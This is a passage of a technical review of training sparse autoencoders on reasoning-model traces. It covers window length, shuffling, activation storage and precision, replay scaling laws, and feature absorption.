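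The window also matters when researchers use the finished SAE. Cheng and colleagues suppress a feature at every token of the thinking block by multiplying the encoder's value by $1-\alpha$, so the encoder must be accurate far beyond token 1,024. Galichin and colleagues steer by adding a fixed multiple of a feature's direction, which doesn't use the encoder during generation. A short training window is therefore a more direct problem for suppression, though it could also have affected the directions that both groups use.

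### Shuffling and the weight of long traces

An SAE reconstructs each activation separately, but the order of activations still affects training because each step averages the gradient over a batch. Galichin and colleagues used batches of 4,096 activations, which is a third of an average AIME trace. Without shuffling, three steps in a row would come from one problem and would mostly adjust the features for its notation and subject. Adam's running average of gradients would help only a little, because at their setting of $\beta_1 = 0.9$ it covers roughly the last ten steps, or about three traces.

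Shuffling also matters for BatchTopK, which keeps the $n \times k$ largest latent activations across the whole batch. A batch from a single trace would therefore have a different cut-off from a mixed one.

A common solution is a mixing buffer. Suppose the buffer holds a million activations, enough for about 80 AIME traces. The training program shuffles the buffer, trains the SAE on half of it, refills the empty half from about 40 new traces and shuffles again. On average, half of a trace's activations leave the buffer in the first round, a quarter in the second and an eighth in the third, so the trace's activations are spread over many batches.

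Long traces still mix less well than web pages. A batch of 4,096 activations from this buffer has about 50 from each of 80 problems. If the buffer held 1,000-token web pages instead, a batch would have about four activations from each of 1,000 pages. Matching that mix with full traces would take a buffer of 1,000 traces, or 12.4 million activations, which is about 100 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

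Recording only 1,024 positions per trace solves most of this, because the original buffer then holds activations from nearly 1,000 traces. With independent windows, shuffling the windows before the model processes them can give a similar result.

Shuffling doesn't change how much each trace contributes. If every token has the same chance of selection, a trace's weight is proportional to its length. With equal numbers of problems from AIME, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, and average traces of 12,400, 7,900 and 3,900 tokens, AIME supplies 51% of the activations, GPQA 33% and MATH-500 16%. Within each set, the traces in which the model repeats its reasoning or keeps rechecking its answer count the most because they are the longest.

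Drawing the same number of positions from every trace would give each problem equal weight. Sampling by token reflects what the model computes over all its output, while sampling by trace makes it less likely that a few very long traces take up much of the dictionary. Capping the number of positions drawn from each trace is a compromise. With a cap of 4,000, the three benchmarks would each contribute about a third of the positions.

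Neither equal weights nor a cap separates a token's position in the trace from the difficulty of the problem. If every trace in this example had the average length for its benchmark, all activations beyond token 7,900 would come from AIME. A feature that seems to respond to late positions might instead respond to competition mathematics.

### Joined texts and FAST

Many pipelines join texts end to end and cut the result into blocks of equal length, which keeps every context window full. A block can then contain the end of one text and the start of another. Unless the researcher masks attention between them, activations in the second text also reflect the unrelated first text.

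Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training (FAST), a 2025 method for instruction-tuned models, avoids such joins. The model processes each dialogue separately, with its chat template, and the resulting activations go into a mixing buffer. "Sequential" refers to how the model processes the text, since the SAE still trains on shuffled activations.

The FAST paper tests the method on seven Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using about 4.7 million samples from instruction and chat datasets. It compares FAST with two SAEs trained on joined blocks, one using the same kind of instruction data and the other using the Pile, a large collection of general text. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, FAST had a mean squared error of 0.65, against 1.51 and 5.20 for the two baselines. The improvement was smaller for JumpReLU SAEs than for standard ReLU ones.

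GPT-4o also rated features from 1 to 5, based on the five sentences that activated each one most strongly. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 21.1% of features scored 4 or 5 with FAST, compared with 10.2% with joined instruction data and 7.0% with joined text from the Pile. Switching from Pile text to instruction data thus added about 3 percentage points, and switching from joined instruction data to FAST added another 11. Some of that second gain may come from the chat template, which FAST applies to every dialogue. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the shares scoring above 3 were 23.5% with FAST, 11.0% with joined instruction data and 7.8% with joined Pile text.

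The error figures are harder to interpret than the ratings. The developers first average the error within each dialogue and then across dialogues:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N H}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{j=1}^{L_i}\|y_{ij}-\hat{y}_{ij}\|_2^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of dialogues, $L_i$ the length of dialogue $i$ in tokens and $H$ the number of values in an activation. Each dialogue has the same weight, so a token in a short dialogue counts more than one in a long dialogue. Five template markers make up 10% of a 50-token dialogue but 1% of a 500-token one. If some of those markers have very large activations, reconstructing a few tokens better could account for much of the improvement. The measure also doesn't divide by the variance, so its values aren't comparable between models.

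FAST addresses the joining of separate texts within a training window, which is common with short chats but rare with reasoning traces. When chats of 300 tokens are joined and cut into windows of 1,024, each window contains about three joins. AIME traces of 12,400 tokens produce about one join every twelve windows. The more common problem for traces is that cutting them separates tokens from earlier text in the same trace, which affects 92% of the tokens.

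Applying FAST to a trace would mean running the model on the whole trace. The results on instruction data make it plausible that this would help, but most of those texts are much shorter than traces, and the experiments didn't include reasoning models.

### First tokens, attention sinks and template markers

In many models, later tokens attend heavily to a few positions, often including the first token of the text. These positions, called attention sinks, tend to have very large activations. Cutting a trace creates more of them. A 12,400-token trace has one first token if the model processes it whole, but thirteen if the researcher cuts it into thirteen independent windows. Twelve of these are ordinary tokens from the middle of the text, such as an equals sign or part of a number. Any unusually large activations at these tokens result only from where the cuts fell, and the SAE may devote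 features with no role in normal use to them.

One remedy is to leave out the first few activations of every window. Another is to start each window with a begin-of-text marker, which then tends to become the sink, so the researcher can drop its activation without losing any of the trace. A SAELens example for GPT-2 starts windows this way and also places an end-of-text marker between joined texts.

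Dropping the first few tokens of each window would miss R1's attention sinks, which are tokens with unusually strong activations. In other models, Goodfire normally finds them at the very beginning of the response. In R1, it found them near the end of the opening "Okay, so the user has asked…", which comes after a problem statement of varying length. Counting from the marker that opens the thinking block would be more reliable, and so would filtering by norm.

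Goodfire hadn't systematically investigated how often these sinks occur or what causes them. It is also unclear whether the smaller distilled models have them. If they do, independent windows cause another mismatch. Only the first window contains the stock opening, so the model processes the rest of the trace without sinks that would normally be in its context.

Goodfire saw features shift between prompt, trace and final response, which makes the choice of training positions more important. For example, a text might have a prompt of 150 tokens, a trace of 12,400 and a final response of 450. The prompt then makes up 1% of the tokens, the trace 95% and the final response 3%. An SAE trained on only the first 1,024 tokens would get 15% of its activations from the prompt and none from the final response. Since R1 seems to treat its stock opening as part of the prompt, the share of prompt-like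 text would be slightly higher than 15%.

A researcher interested only in reasoning can run the model on the full sequence but record activations only from positions after the stock opening and before the end of the thinking block. The prompt still influences these activations but isn't part of the training data. To cover all three parts, the researcher can instead draw a set number of positions from each. Labeling each stored activation with its part would also let the researcher score the three separately.

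Template markers also need care. Of the AIME trace's thirteen windows, only the first contains the marker that opens the thinking block, and only the last contains the one that closes it. The eleven windows between them have neither, as if the researcher had stripped the markers from the text. Truncation keeps the opening marker but always loses the closing one.

These markers may carry more than formatting. FAST's developers amplified the feature that was most active on the marker that opens a turn in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At moderate strengths, they judged the answers more detailed and better organised, but stronger steering made the text repetitive and incoherent. A similar feature in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had only a slight effect. They describe results for only three questions, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason not to discard every marker automatically. Dividing each activation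 by its own norm before training would keep the markers and stop the largest activations from dominating the loss. However, the SAE would then have no information about the norms, which may affect the model's computation.

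## Collecting and storing activations from long traces

A reasoning trace takes up little space as text and a great deal as activations. The storage needed is

$$\text{bytes} = T \times d \times L \times b$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $d$ the width of an activation, $L$ the number of layers recorded and $b$ the bytes per number. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, $d$ is 4,096. A 16-bit number takes two bytes, so one activation takes 8,192 bytes. An average AIME trace of 12,400 tokens therefore takes about 102 MB at one layer and 3.3 GB at all 32. As token IDs, at four bytes each, the same trace takes about 50 KB.

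Activations for a billion tokens, the number Galichin and colleagues used, take up 8.2 TB per layer. Storing all six layers for which they trained SAEs would take 49 TB. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* gives 9.54 tebibytes (10.5 TB) for 1.28 billion activations of the same width, which agrees with the formula.

The largest published totals come from Google DeepMind. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) saved about 20 PiB (22.5 petabytes) of activations from three places in every layer of two models. They stored 32-bit numbers, which take twice the space of 16-bit numbers. The residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers per token, so the formula gives 104 TiB for 8 billion tokens at one place in one layer, and they report about 100 TiB. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2, nearly five times the Gemma Scope total.

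Full-trace sampling at 1,024 positions brings an average AIME trace down to 8.4 MB per layer.

### Caching to disk or collecting during training

A researcher can store activations on disk and train from the stored copy (caching), or run the language model alongside the SAE and discard each activation after use. SAELens supports both. Its guide recommends caching when trying out different training settings, but warns that the activations may not fit on disk.

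Which one is cheaper depends mainly on how many SAEs will use the same activations. Suppose producing one activation costs $C_{\text{gen}}$ and training one SAE on it costs $C_{\text{SAE}}$. Then $m$ SAEs, each trained on the same $N$ activations, cost

$$\text{separate runs: } mN\,(C_{\text{gen}} + C_{\text{SAE}}), \qquad \text{one cache: } N\,(C_{\text{gen}} + m\,C_{\text{SAE}})$$

plus the cost of the disk for the cache. For a 65,536-feature SAE at layer 19 of an 8-billion-parameter model, a standard count of arithmetic operations makes $C_{\text{gen}}$ roughly three times $C_{\text{SAE}}$. If $C_{\text{SAE}}$ is one unit, a single SAE costs 4 units per activation either way, and caching only adds the disk. Six SAEs with different sparsity settings cost 24 units in separate runs but 9 with a cache.

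Sampling positions from whole traces makes caching more useful, because the model processes about twelve tokens for every activation recorded. $C_{\text{gen}}$ rises to about 36 units, and the six SAEs require 222 units in separate runs, compared with 42 with a cache.

However, a researcher who knows all six settings in advance can get the same saving without a cache by training the six SAEs side by side on one stream of activations. Lieberum and colleagues say that collecting activations during training would be better in this case, or when disk space or fast disks are lacking. They cached because they wanted to vary the sparsity and retrain at will. They calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. This estimate is based on their own infrastructure, but they expect it to hold generally. Replay lowers the cost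 of caching further, since a smaller cache can serve the same training run.

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) compared caching activations with recomputing them for cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs and need activations from every layer. Reading from a cache was faster than recomputing, but writing the cache took extra time, so caching saved time overall only after enough reuse. Several machines can write parts of the cache at once, which reduces the amount of reuse needed.

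A cache also needs fast disks, because SAEs are shallow and process activations quickly. Lieberum and colleagues found that training one SAE on Gemma 2 9B required reading more than 1 GiB per second. In their example, a training step takes 45 milliseconds for a batch of 4,096 activations, which is about 1.3 GB per second at Gemma 2 9B's width. To avoid reading the same data separately for each SAE, they ran servers that read it once and passed it to several training jobs.

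### Generating traces first

A model has to generate its own traces by decoding, one token at a time. It could save its activations during decoding, but it is usually better to finish the traces first and then save the activations in a separate prefill pass over them.

The second pass (prefill) takes little GPU time compared with the first (decode). During decode, the GPU reads the model's weights from memory for every new token, about 16 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. Batching lets many traces share each read, but each trace still advances by only one token per step. During prefill, the GPU processes thousands of tokens from the same trace each time it reads the weights.

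Waiting until a trace is finished also lets the researcher choose which activations to record, based on where the thinking block ends, whether the answer was correct, or a random sample of positions from the whole trace. The text takes little space, so the researcher can keep all of it and later collect activations from another layer by running another prefill, without decoding again.

Attention adds only about a fifth to the compute needed to prefill an average AIME trace, but its share grows with length. In an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, attention takes about half a million operations per pair of tokens, while everything else takes about 16 billion per token. The two totals would be equal for a trace of around 61,000 tokens.

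Memory can become a problem sooner. The model stores vectors called keys and values so that later tokens can attend to earlier ones. In Llama-3.1-8B these take 128 KiB per token across all layers, or 1.6 GB for the trace, sixteen times as much as the activations from one layer. A simple implementation of attention would also store a score for every pair of positions, nearly 10 GB per layer, but standard GPU code now computes the scores in blocks and never stores them all. Predicting the next token at every position would take another 3.2 GB for the scores over the vocabulary. Collecting activations doesn't require those predictions, so the model can stop at the last layer the researcher wants.

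Traces also vary a lot in length, so padding them all to match the longest wastes computation. A batch with one trace of 12,400 tokens and three of 3,900 would occupy 49,600 positions, just over half of them padding.

### Goodfire's pipeline for Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI's reasoning model with about a trillion parameters. Goodfire recorded activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens, using its own modified version of SGLang, an open-source inference server that runs large models efficiently for many requests at once.

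The traces already exist when collection starts, so the server only has to do prefill. To avoid padding, it joins the tokens of unrelated sequences into one long list, called a flattened batch. A mask limits each token's attention to its own sequence. The server processes long sequences in fixed-size pieces, which is called chunked prefill. Unlike the independent windows in the previous section, these chunks don't cut off the context. The server keeps the keys and values from earlier chunks, so a token in the third chunk can still attend to the problem statement.

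The model is too large for one GPU, so SGLang splits each layer's calculations across eight. Goodfire records the residual stream just after the GPUs combine their results for the layer, because recording at an arbitrary point would yield eight partial results instead of the complete activation.

Moving the activations off the GPU is the next difficulty, since the model would slow down badly if it had to wait for each transfer. Goodfire splits the work into steps that run at their own pace:

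1. The GPU copies the activations into a reserved area of its own memory, which is fast, and continues with the next batch.
2. The program adds a small record to a queue, with the location of the copy, the information about its source and a signal that shows when the copy is complete.
3. A separate thread waits for that signal and transfers the activations to a reserved area of the computer's main memory.
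4. Another thread sorts the activations by sequence, compresses them and writes them to disk.

Sorting is necessary because one trace may arrive in several chunks, each mixed with other sequences. For example, with a chunk size of 4,096 tokens, the third chunk of an AIME trace might follow 3,000 tokens from another sequence in a flattened batch. The activation in row 3,808 of that batch is at position 808 in the chunk. Two full chunks came before it, so its position in the trace is 2 × 4,096 + 808 = 9,000. Goodfire stores a sequence ID, token offsets and chunk indices with the activations so that later programs can reassemble the trace.

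Storing an eight-byte trace ID and a four-byte position with each 8,192-byte activation adds only 0.15% to its size. Without them, a researcher couldn't calculate the error at different trace depths or keep all activations from one problem out of the training set. A mistake in the offsets would also attach every activation to the wrong token. *How Small Can We Go?* (Yeung, 2026) describes a check for this that compares a cache with a copy of itself shifted by one token. The shift lowered the correlation between feature strengths from exactly 1 to between 0.15 and 0.38.

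Goodfire's time estimates are mostly correct. At 14,000 tokens per second on each eight-GPU node, ten nodes process 3 billion tokens in 5.95 hours, close to the stated six. One node would need about two and a half days. Goodfire also says that a naive approach at 100 tokens per second would take over a year, but it would take 347 days. The six hours don't include generating the text, and Goodfire gives no time for that. For a researcher who has to generate the traces, this could easily take longer than collecting the activations.

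The compressed activations take up about 33 TB, or 11,000 bytes each. Goodfire doesn't state the width or the number format, but Kimi K2's published configuration has a width of 7,168. At that width, the uncompressed activations would take up 43 TB at 16 bits per number or 21.5 TB at 8 bits. Judging only from the total, Goodfire probably kept 16-bit numbers and compressed them without loss, saving about a quarter of the space.

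### Storing activations at lower precision

Storing activations in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 saves more space but changes their values. To test how this affects the features, Yeung stored 20 million activations from GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, in several formats. For each format, Yeung trained a TopK SAE with the same random seed and data order, then checked which features from the 32-bit version reappeared. A feature counts as reappearing if its strengths correlate above 0.9 with those of some feature in the new SAE.

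In the table below, the sizes are calculated for a width of 4,096, while the last column gives Yeung's results for GPT-2.

| Stored format | Bytes per activation | Average AIME trace | A billion tokens | Features that reappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, same seed | 16,384 | 203 MB | 16.4 TB | 100% |
| 16-bit (fp16) | 8,192 | 102 MB | 8.2 TB | 59% |
| 8-bit, one scale per token | 4,100 | 51 MB | 4.1 TB | 47% |
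| 4-bit, standardised | 2,052 | 25 MB | 2.1 TB | 38% |
| 32-bit, different seed | 16,384 | 203 MB | 16.4 TB | 23% |
| 4-bit, one scale per token | 2,052 | 25 MB | 2.1 TB | 16% |

SAE training is so sensitive that almost any early change produces a somewhat different dictionary, so the 59% figure doesn't mean that 16-bit storage destroyed two fifths of the features. Changing just one value in a million by the smallest step a 32-bit number allows already reduced the figure to 70.5%. It is more useful to compare the effect of each storage format with that of a new seed, because researchers already accept that source of variation. By that standard, 8-bit storage and standardised 4-bit storage are acceptable, but the simple 4-bit format is not.

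The simple format fails because a few numbers in an activation are much larger than the rest. For the activation (70, 3, −2, 1), a 4-bit format with whole-number levels from −7 to 7 needs a step of 10 to reach 70, so the other three values round to zero. Standardising before rounding subtracts each coordinate's average over the dataset and divides by its standard deviation. If the averages are (68, 0, 0, 0) and the standard deviations are (2, 2, 2, 1), the activation becomes (1, 1.5, −1, 1). Rounding that to the same number of levels and undoing the standardisation gives about (70.1, 3, −2.1, 1.1).

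The problem was worse in the larger Pythia-1.4B, where the simple 4-bit format kept only 2.8% of features at layer 8 and 0.8% at layer 16, compared with 15.7% and 18.4% for a new seed. Ten times the training on GPT-2 raised agreement between seeds to 42% but left the simple 4-bit format at about 16%.

Reconstruction scores would hardly show the differences between the better storage formats. On GPT-2, moving from 16-bit storage to a 4-bit format that standardises and then rotates the activations raised the unexplained share of the variance only from 13.55% to 13.59%, but the share of features that reappeared fell from 59% to 38%.

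For reasoning traces, the main gap in this evidence is that it excludes rare features. Yeung counts only features active on more than 0.1% of tokens, which leaves out about 60% of the dictionary. A feature that activates once in a 12,400-token trace has about a twelfth of the frequency needed to be counted. The tests also used ordinary text and models much smaller than current reasoning models.

Fitting more activations on disk doesn't necessarily improve the SAE. In one test, Yeung filled the same amount of disk space with either 20 million activations at 16 bits or 79 million in standardised 4-bit form. The two resulting SAEs agreed equally well with reference SAEs trained on 32-bit activations from new text. The 4-bit format sped up training by at most 9% over 32-bit storage on an A100 GPU, and decoding it on the CPU made training slower. The extra activations could be more valuable for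 traces, where neighbouring tokens come from the same problem, but nobody seems to have tested that.

Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers but with only two or three significant digits. Storing these models' activations in bfloat16 loses nothing. Converting them to fp16 can be risky, since fp16 can't represent values above 65,504. On GPT-2, Yeung found that running the model in bfloat16 instead of 32-bit precision made it 2.2 times as fast. This degraded the features slightly more than careful 8-bit storage did, but with three times the training that difference was indistinguishable from noise.

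*CLT-Forge* can store activations in 8 bits and then compress them with zstd, a general lossless method. Draye and colleagues report that this reduced a cache of 300 million tokens, covering all layers of Llama-3.2-1B, from about 20 TB to 4 TB. They also report a maximum reduction of 3.6 times, which would leave 5.6 TB, so at least one of these figures must be imprecise. The reconstruction error was 12.5%. If this is the length of the difference relative to the length of the original activation, as in Yeung's tests, it is higher than the 10% for standardised 4-bit storage.

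One possible reason is that *CLT-Forge* uses a single scale per layer for each block of activations, so one extreme activation can reduce the precision of every other token in its block. If that activation's largest value is 50 times the usual maximum, only two or three of an 8-bit format's 127 positive levels are left for ordinary tokens. R1's traces have unusually strong activations in their stock opening, so a separate scale for each token would be safer.

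### Rare tokens with very large activations

Yeung gives no separate reconstruction score for tokens with very large activations. The closest measurement is in *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, where chanind-goodfire trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B at different precisions, using 500 million tokens each. chanind-goodfire then scored the SAEs on tokens at the start of a sequence, which were not in the training data. The activations for these tokens are about 14 times as large as ordinary ones in Gemma and about 55 times as large in Qwen.

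Storing the SAE's weights in bfloat16 made almost no difference. The damage came from the optimizer state, the two running averages that Adam keeps for every weight. Storing these averages in 8 bits raised the error on start tokens to 23 times the full-precision error for Gemma and 5.6 times for Qwen. Performance did not detectably drop on a standard set of 113 classification tasks, which average over ordinary tokens.

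Stochastic rounding removed most of the damage. It rounds up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the result is correct on average. For example, 2.3 becomes 2 with 70% probability and 3 with 30% probability, so small updates add up over many steps instead of being rounded away. This reduced the error on Gemma from 23 times to 2.1 times that of full precision and made each step take about 1.6% longer.

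According to SAELens, SAEs often train poorly in bfloat16, for unknown reasons. This doesn't necessarily conflict with chanind-goodfire's more favorable results, because chanind-goodfire kept several sensitive calculations in 32 bits, and the error rose by 22% when the optimizer state was also in bfloat16.

These results don't directly show what happens to strong activations inside a trace, because the start tokens were absent from training. An SAE trained on R1's stock opening might handle it better. But a large error on ten tokens might barely change an average over 12,400, so a researcher who lowers the precision anywhere in the pipeline should separately measure the error on the tokens with the largest activations.

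## How many distinct activations a dictionary needs

Storing fewer activations and training on each one several times can save far more disk space than lowering their precision. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov measured how few distinct activations are enough. They fixed the total number of activations an SAE trains on, counting repeats, and varied how many were distinct.

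### The replay experiments

The main experiments used activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B on FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The researchers trained BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 32 active features per token and four widths, from 16k to 128k features. They trained each width with three budgets (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion activations) and eight buffer sizes, from 1/128 of the budget to the full budget, for a total of 96 runs. At the largest budget, the smallest buffer holds 10 million activations and the SAE passes over it 128 times.

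EV on held-out text rose quickly with buffer size and then levelled off. For the 32k dictionary at the smallest budget, EV was 0.587 with 1 million distinct activations and 0.661 with 128 million, but 16 million were enough to come within 0.005 of the higher figure. For each width and budget, the table gives the smallest buffer that came within 0.005 of the best EV, which is shown in brackets.

| Features | 128M budget | 640M budget | 1.28B budget | Passes at 1.28B |
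|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 8M (0.639) | 20M (0.652) | 20M (0.653) | 64 |
| 32k | 16M (0.661) | 40M (0.680) | 40M (0.681) | 32 |
| 64k | 16M (0.665) | 80M (0.700) | 80M (0.703) | 16 |
| 128k | 16M (0.673) | 80M (0.711) | 160M (0.720) | 8 |

Koriagin and colleagues report ranges from these sizes to the next size they tested. At the largest budget, the range is 20–40 million activations for 16k features and 160–320 million for 128k. The lower end of each range was already enough, so the rest is a safety margin. The true threshold for 16k features could be between 10 and 20 million.

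At the largest budget, doubling the width doubles the buffer a dictionary needs, to about 1,200 distinct activations per feature at every width. With 32 features active per token, the average feature is active about 39,000 times in a buffer of that size. Doubling the budget from 640 million left the threshold unchanged for the three narrower dictionaries but doubled it for the one with 128k features. The best EV for that dictionary also rose, so it may need even more distinct activations if trained for longer.

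For a 32k dictionary, storing 40 million activations and training on each 32 times takes 0.33 TB, compared with 10.5 TB for storing 1.28 billion distinct activations. Compute falls by less than storage does, because the SAE still trains on 1.28 billion activations, counting repeats. By a standard count of operations, producing an activation at layer 15 takes about four times as much compute as one training step on it for an SAE of this width. If that training step is one unit, a run without replay takes 5 units per activation and a run with 32 passes takes 4/32 + 1, or about 1.1, which reduces compute by a factor of 4.4. If the researcher records only one token in twelve from whole traces, producing each recorded activation takes about 48 units, and replay reduces compute by a factor of roughly 20. These are estimates, since the study did not measure running times.

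### The value of a repeated activation

The study adapts a formula from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who trained language models on repeated text. The formula assumes that after $r$ repetitions, another pass is worth $e^{-r/R^*}$ of a first pass. Let $U$ be the number of distinct activations, $N$ the training budget and $R = N/U - 1$ the number of repetitions. Integrating the value from 0 to $R$ gives an effective number of activations:

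$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

With few repetitions, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is close to $N$. With many, it approaches $U(1 + R^*)$, and further passes add almost nothing. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated $R^*$ at about 15 for language models. Koriagin and colleagues got 13.7 for SAEs when they used one value for all widths, but the fit improved when $R^*$ could vary with the width $D$:

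$$R^* = 103.3\,D^{-0.526}, \qquad \text{EV} = 0.760 - 0.328\,D^{-0.486} - 0.440\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-0.477}$$

The fitted constants reproduce the measured EVs when $D$ is in thousands of features and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is in millions of activations. $R^*$ is then 24 for a 16k dictionary, 17 for 32k, 12 for 64k and 8 for 128k, so wider dictionaries benefit from fewer repetitions. In the formula for EV, the first subtracted term is the loss from limited width and the second is the loss from limited data.

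When the 32k dictionary is trained on 40 million distinct activations with a budget of 1.28 billion, each activation repeats 31 times. $N_{\text{eff}}$ is about 603 million, under half the budget, because repeats are worth much less than fresh activations. The predicted EV is 0.760 − 0.061 − 0.021 = 0.678, compared with 0.685 for 1.28 billion distinct activations. The gap is small because, by this point, more data of any kind barely raises EV.

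The typical error of the fit is 0.0048, almost as large as the 0.005 tolerance that defines the plateau, so the formula is a rough guide for choosing a buffer. In six of the twelve combinations of width and budget, the buffer chosen using the formula is one size larger than the one chosen from the measurements. The example above is probably one of them, since the predicted gap of 0.006 is just over the tolerance. The formula predicted the results for the middle budget from the other two more accurately, with a typical error of 0.003. Its predictions for the 128k dictionary from the narrower ones were less accurate at the two smaller budgets, where that dictionary was undertrained.

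The formula also cannot represent harm from replay, because $N_{\text{eff}}$ never falls below $U$. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that, in about a quarter of the cases that could be checked, a language model trained on repeated text ended up worse than one trained on the same text once. SAEs are probably less prone to this, since each activation gives them thousands of numbers to reconstruct, while each token gives a language model only one prediction to learn from.

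### Other layers, models and texts

EV also levelled off at layers 5 and 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, and near the middle of three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. All these tests used 32k features and the largest budget. The plateau ranged from 0.681 at Llama's layer 15 to 0.796 for the smallest Qwen3 model. At the 640-million budget, BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs all needed 40 million distinct activations.

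The researchers then replaced the web pages with mathematical text from FineMath and with Python code. Python needed 40 million activations, the same as ordinary web text, and mathematics needed 80 million. The real difference may be small, because mathematics missed the tolerance by only 0.0015 at 40 million and the next size tested was 80 million. The tolerance matters just as much, since halving it to 0.0025 doubles the buffer for Python and doubling it to 0.01 halves the buffer.

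Each combination was run only once, so the variation in EV between random seeds is unknown. The overall trend is convincing because EV rises smoothly and levels off across many runs, but a difference of a few thousandths between two runs could be due to the seed.

The study did not test reasoning traces. FineMath is the closest text it used, and it consists of mathematical web pages.

### Features that change after EV levels off

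EV is an average over all tokens, so rare features barely affect it. Suppose a feature is active once in a 12,400-token trace and accounts for 10% of the variance at that token. Losing it would lower the average EV by about 0.000008. An SAE could lack 600 such features and stay within the 0.005 tolerance.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million, using FineWeb text and three models, including Gemma 2 2B. Loss recovered was close to the reference's even with less data, but the features differed from the reference's. A feature counted as recovered only if its encoder and decoder directions were most similar to those of the same reference feature, both with a cosine similarity above 0.7. For a BatchTopK SAE with 16k features on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of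 features were recovered at 5 million activations, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

Some of this may come from shorter training. Ghosh and colleagues say they used each selected activation once and kept the number of training steps fixed, which can't both be true with the same batch size. If they used each activation once in batches of 2,048, the smallest run took about 2,400 steps and the reference about 244,000. The natural baseline is the match between two full-size runs with different seeds, which can itself be low. In Yeung's tests on GPT-2, only 23% of features reappeared with a new seed. The result still suggests that an EV plateau isn't good evidence that the features have settled.

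Feature absorption also does not follow the EV plateau. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) introduced the term for cases where a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over its role. In one Gemma Scope SAE, a feature that appeared to represent words starting with S stayed inactive on the word "short". A feature for that word activated instead and contributed the "starts with S" direction.

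Pressure towards sparsity causes this. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can represent both facts with one active feature instead of two and still reconstruct the activation. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four known features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, the SAE added the general feature's direction to the specific feature and switched the general feature off when the two occurred together. In a reasoning trace, a feature for the word "Wait" could similarly absorb a feature for rechecking a step, leaving the rechecking feature inactive on that word. A researcher who used the rechecking feature to count rechecks would then miss many of them.

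Koriagin and colleagues measured absorption for 24 of their SAEs at the 640-million budget. Absorption did not fall steadily as the buffer grew, and it rose for the 32k and 64k dictionaries, although they describe the changes as small. Ghosh and colleagues found no consistent improvement with more data, and SAEs trained on less data often scored better than the 500-million reference. This makes sense if absorption comes from the training objective, because an SAE that has learned more precisely which features occur together can exploit those patterns more fully. Both studies used the absorption test from SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, which is based on the first letters of words. Nobody seems to have measured absorption for features of reasoning.

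### Coverage and correlation within a trace

Koriagin and colleagues explain the need for diversity with a simple argument. An SAE can't learn a feature that never occurs in its buffer, however often it passes over the data. If samples are independent and a feature is active with probability $p$, the probability that it is missing from all $U$ samples is

$$(1-p)^U$$

A buffer of 40 million activations would hold about 4,000 examples of a feature active on one token in 10,000, and the chance of it holding none would be practically zero. The researchers note that real activations are correlated, so they use this argument only as motivation, not as a guarantee.

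The argument is much weaker for reasoning traces than for web pages. A buffer of 40 million tokens holds about 3,200 traces of 12,400 tokens each. Suppose the feature represents generating functions, a technique needed for one problem in 1,000, and is active on a tenth of the tokens in those traces. It is still active on one token in 10,000 overall. But with one trace per problem, the chance that none of the 3,200 problems needs the technique is $0.999^{3{,}200}$, or about 4%. If the buffer instead has 100 traces for each of 32 problems, that chance rises to 97%.

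Even when the feature is present, its 4,000 or so examples come from about three problems, so the SAE may learn a direction that mixes generating functions with details of those problems. Examples of reasoning habits come from more varied problems. If the model rechecks a step in almost every trace, 3,200 traces provide examples from about 3,200 different problems. The shortage of distinct problems mainly affects features tied to subject matter and to unusual approaches.

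Statisticians have a standard correction for clustered samples like these. With $m$ tokens from each trace and an average correlation $\rho$ between two tokens from the same trace, $U$ tokens are worth about

$$\frac{U}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If $\rho$ were 0.05, 40 million tokens from whole traces would be worth about 64,000 independent tokens. The same number from 1,000-token web pages would be worth about 785,000. Matching the web pages would take about twelve times as many trace tokens, or 39,000 traces. The correction applies to estimates of an average, such as how often a feature is active, and doesn't translate directly into EV. The value of 0.05 is also only an illustration.

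Researchers could measure the $\rho$ in the correction directly on traces. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, made a similar measurement for five language models on ordinary text. They standardised the activations and calculated the average dot product between two positions at increasing distances. The average fell with distance but levelled off above zero, because all tokens in a text share that text's average activation. For a long trace, this level is roughly $\rho$. The level was higher in later layers, so an SAE for a later layer may need more traces for the same diversity.

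Activations from nearby tokens overlap even more. *Priors in Time* reports that the preceding 500 activations can account for up to 80% of the variance of the next one, again on ordinary text. Some of this overlap is unavoidable because any 500 activations span a large share of the available dimensions. The remaining 20% or more is new at each token, so additional tokens from the same trace still have some value.

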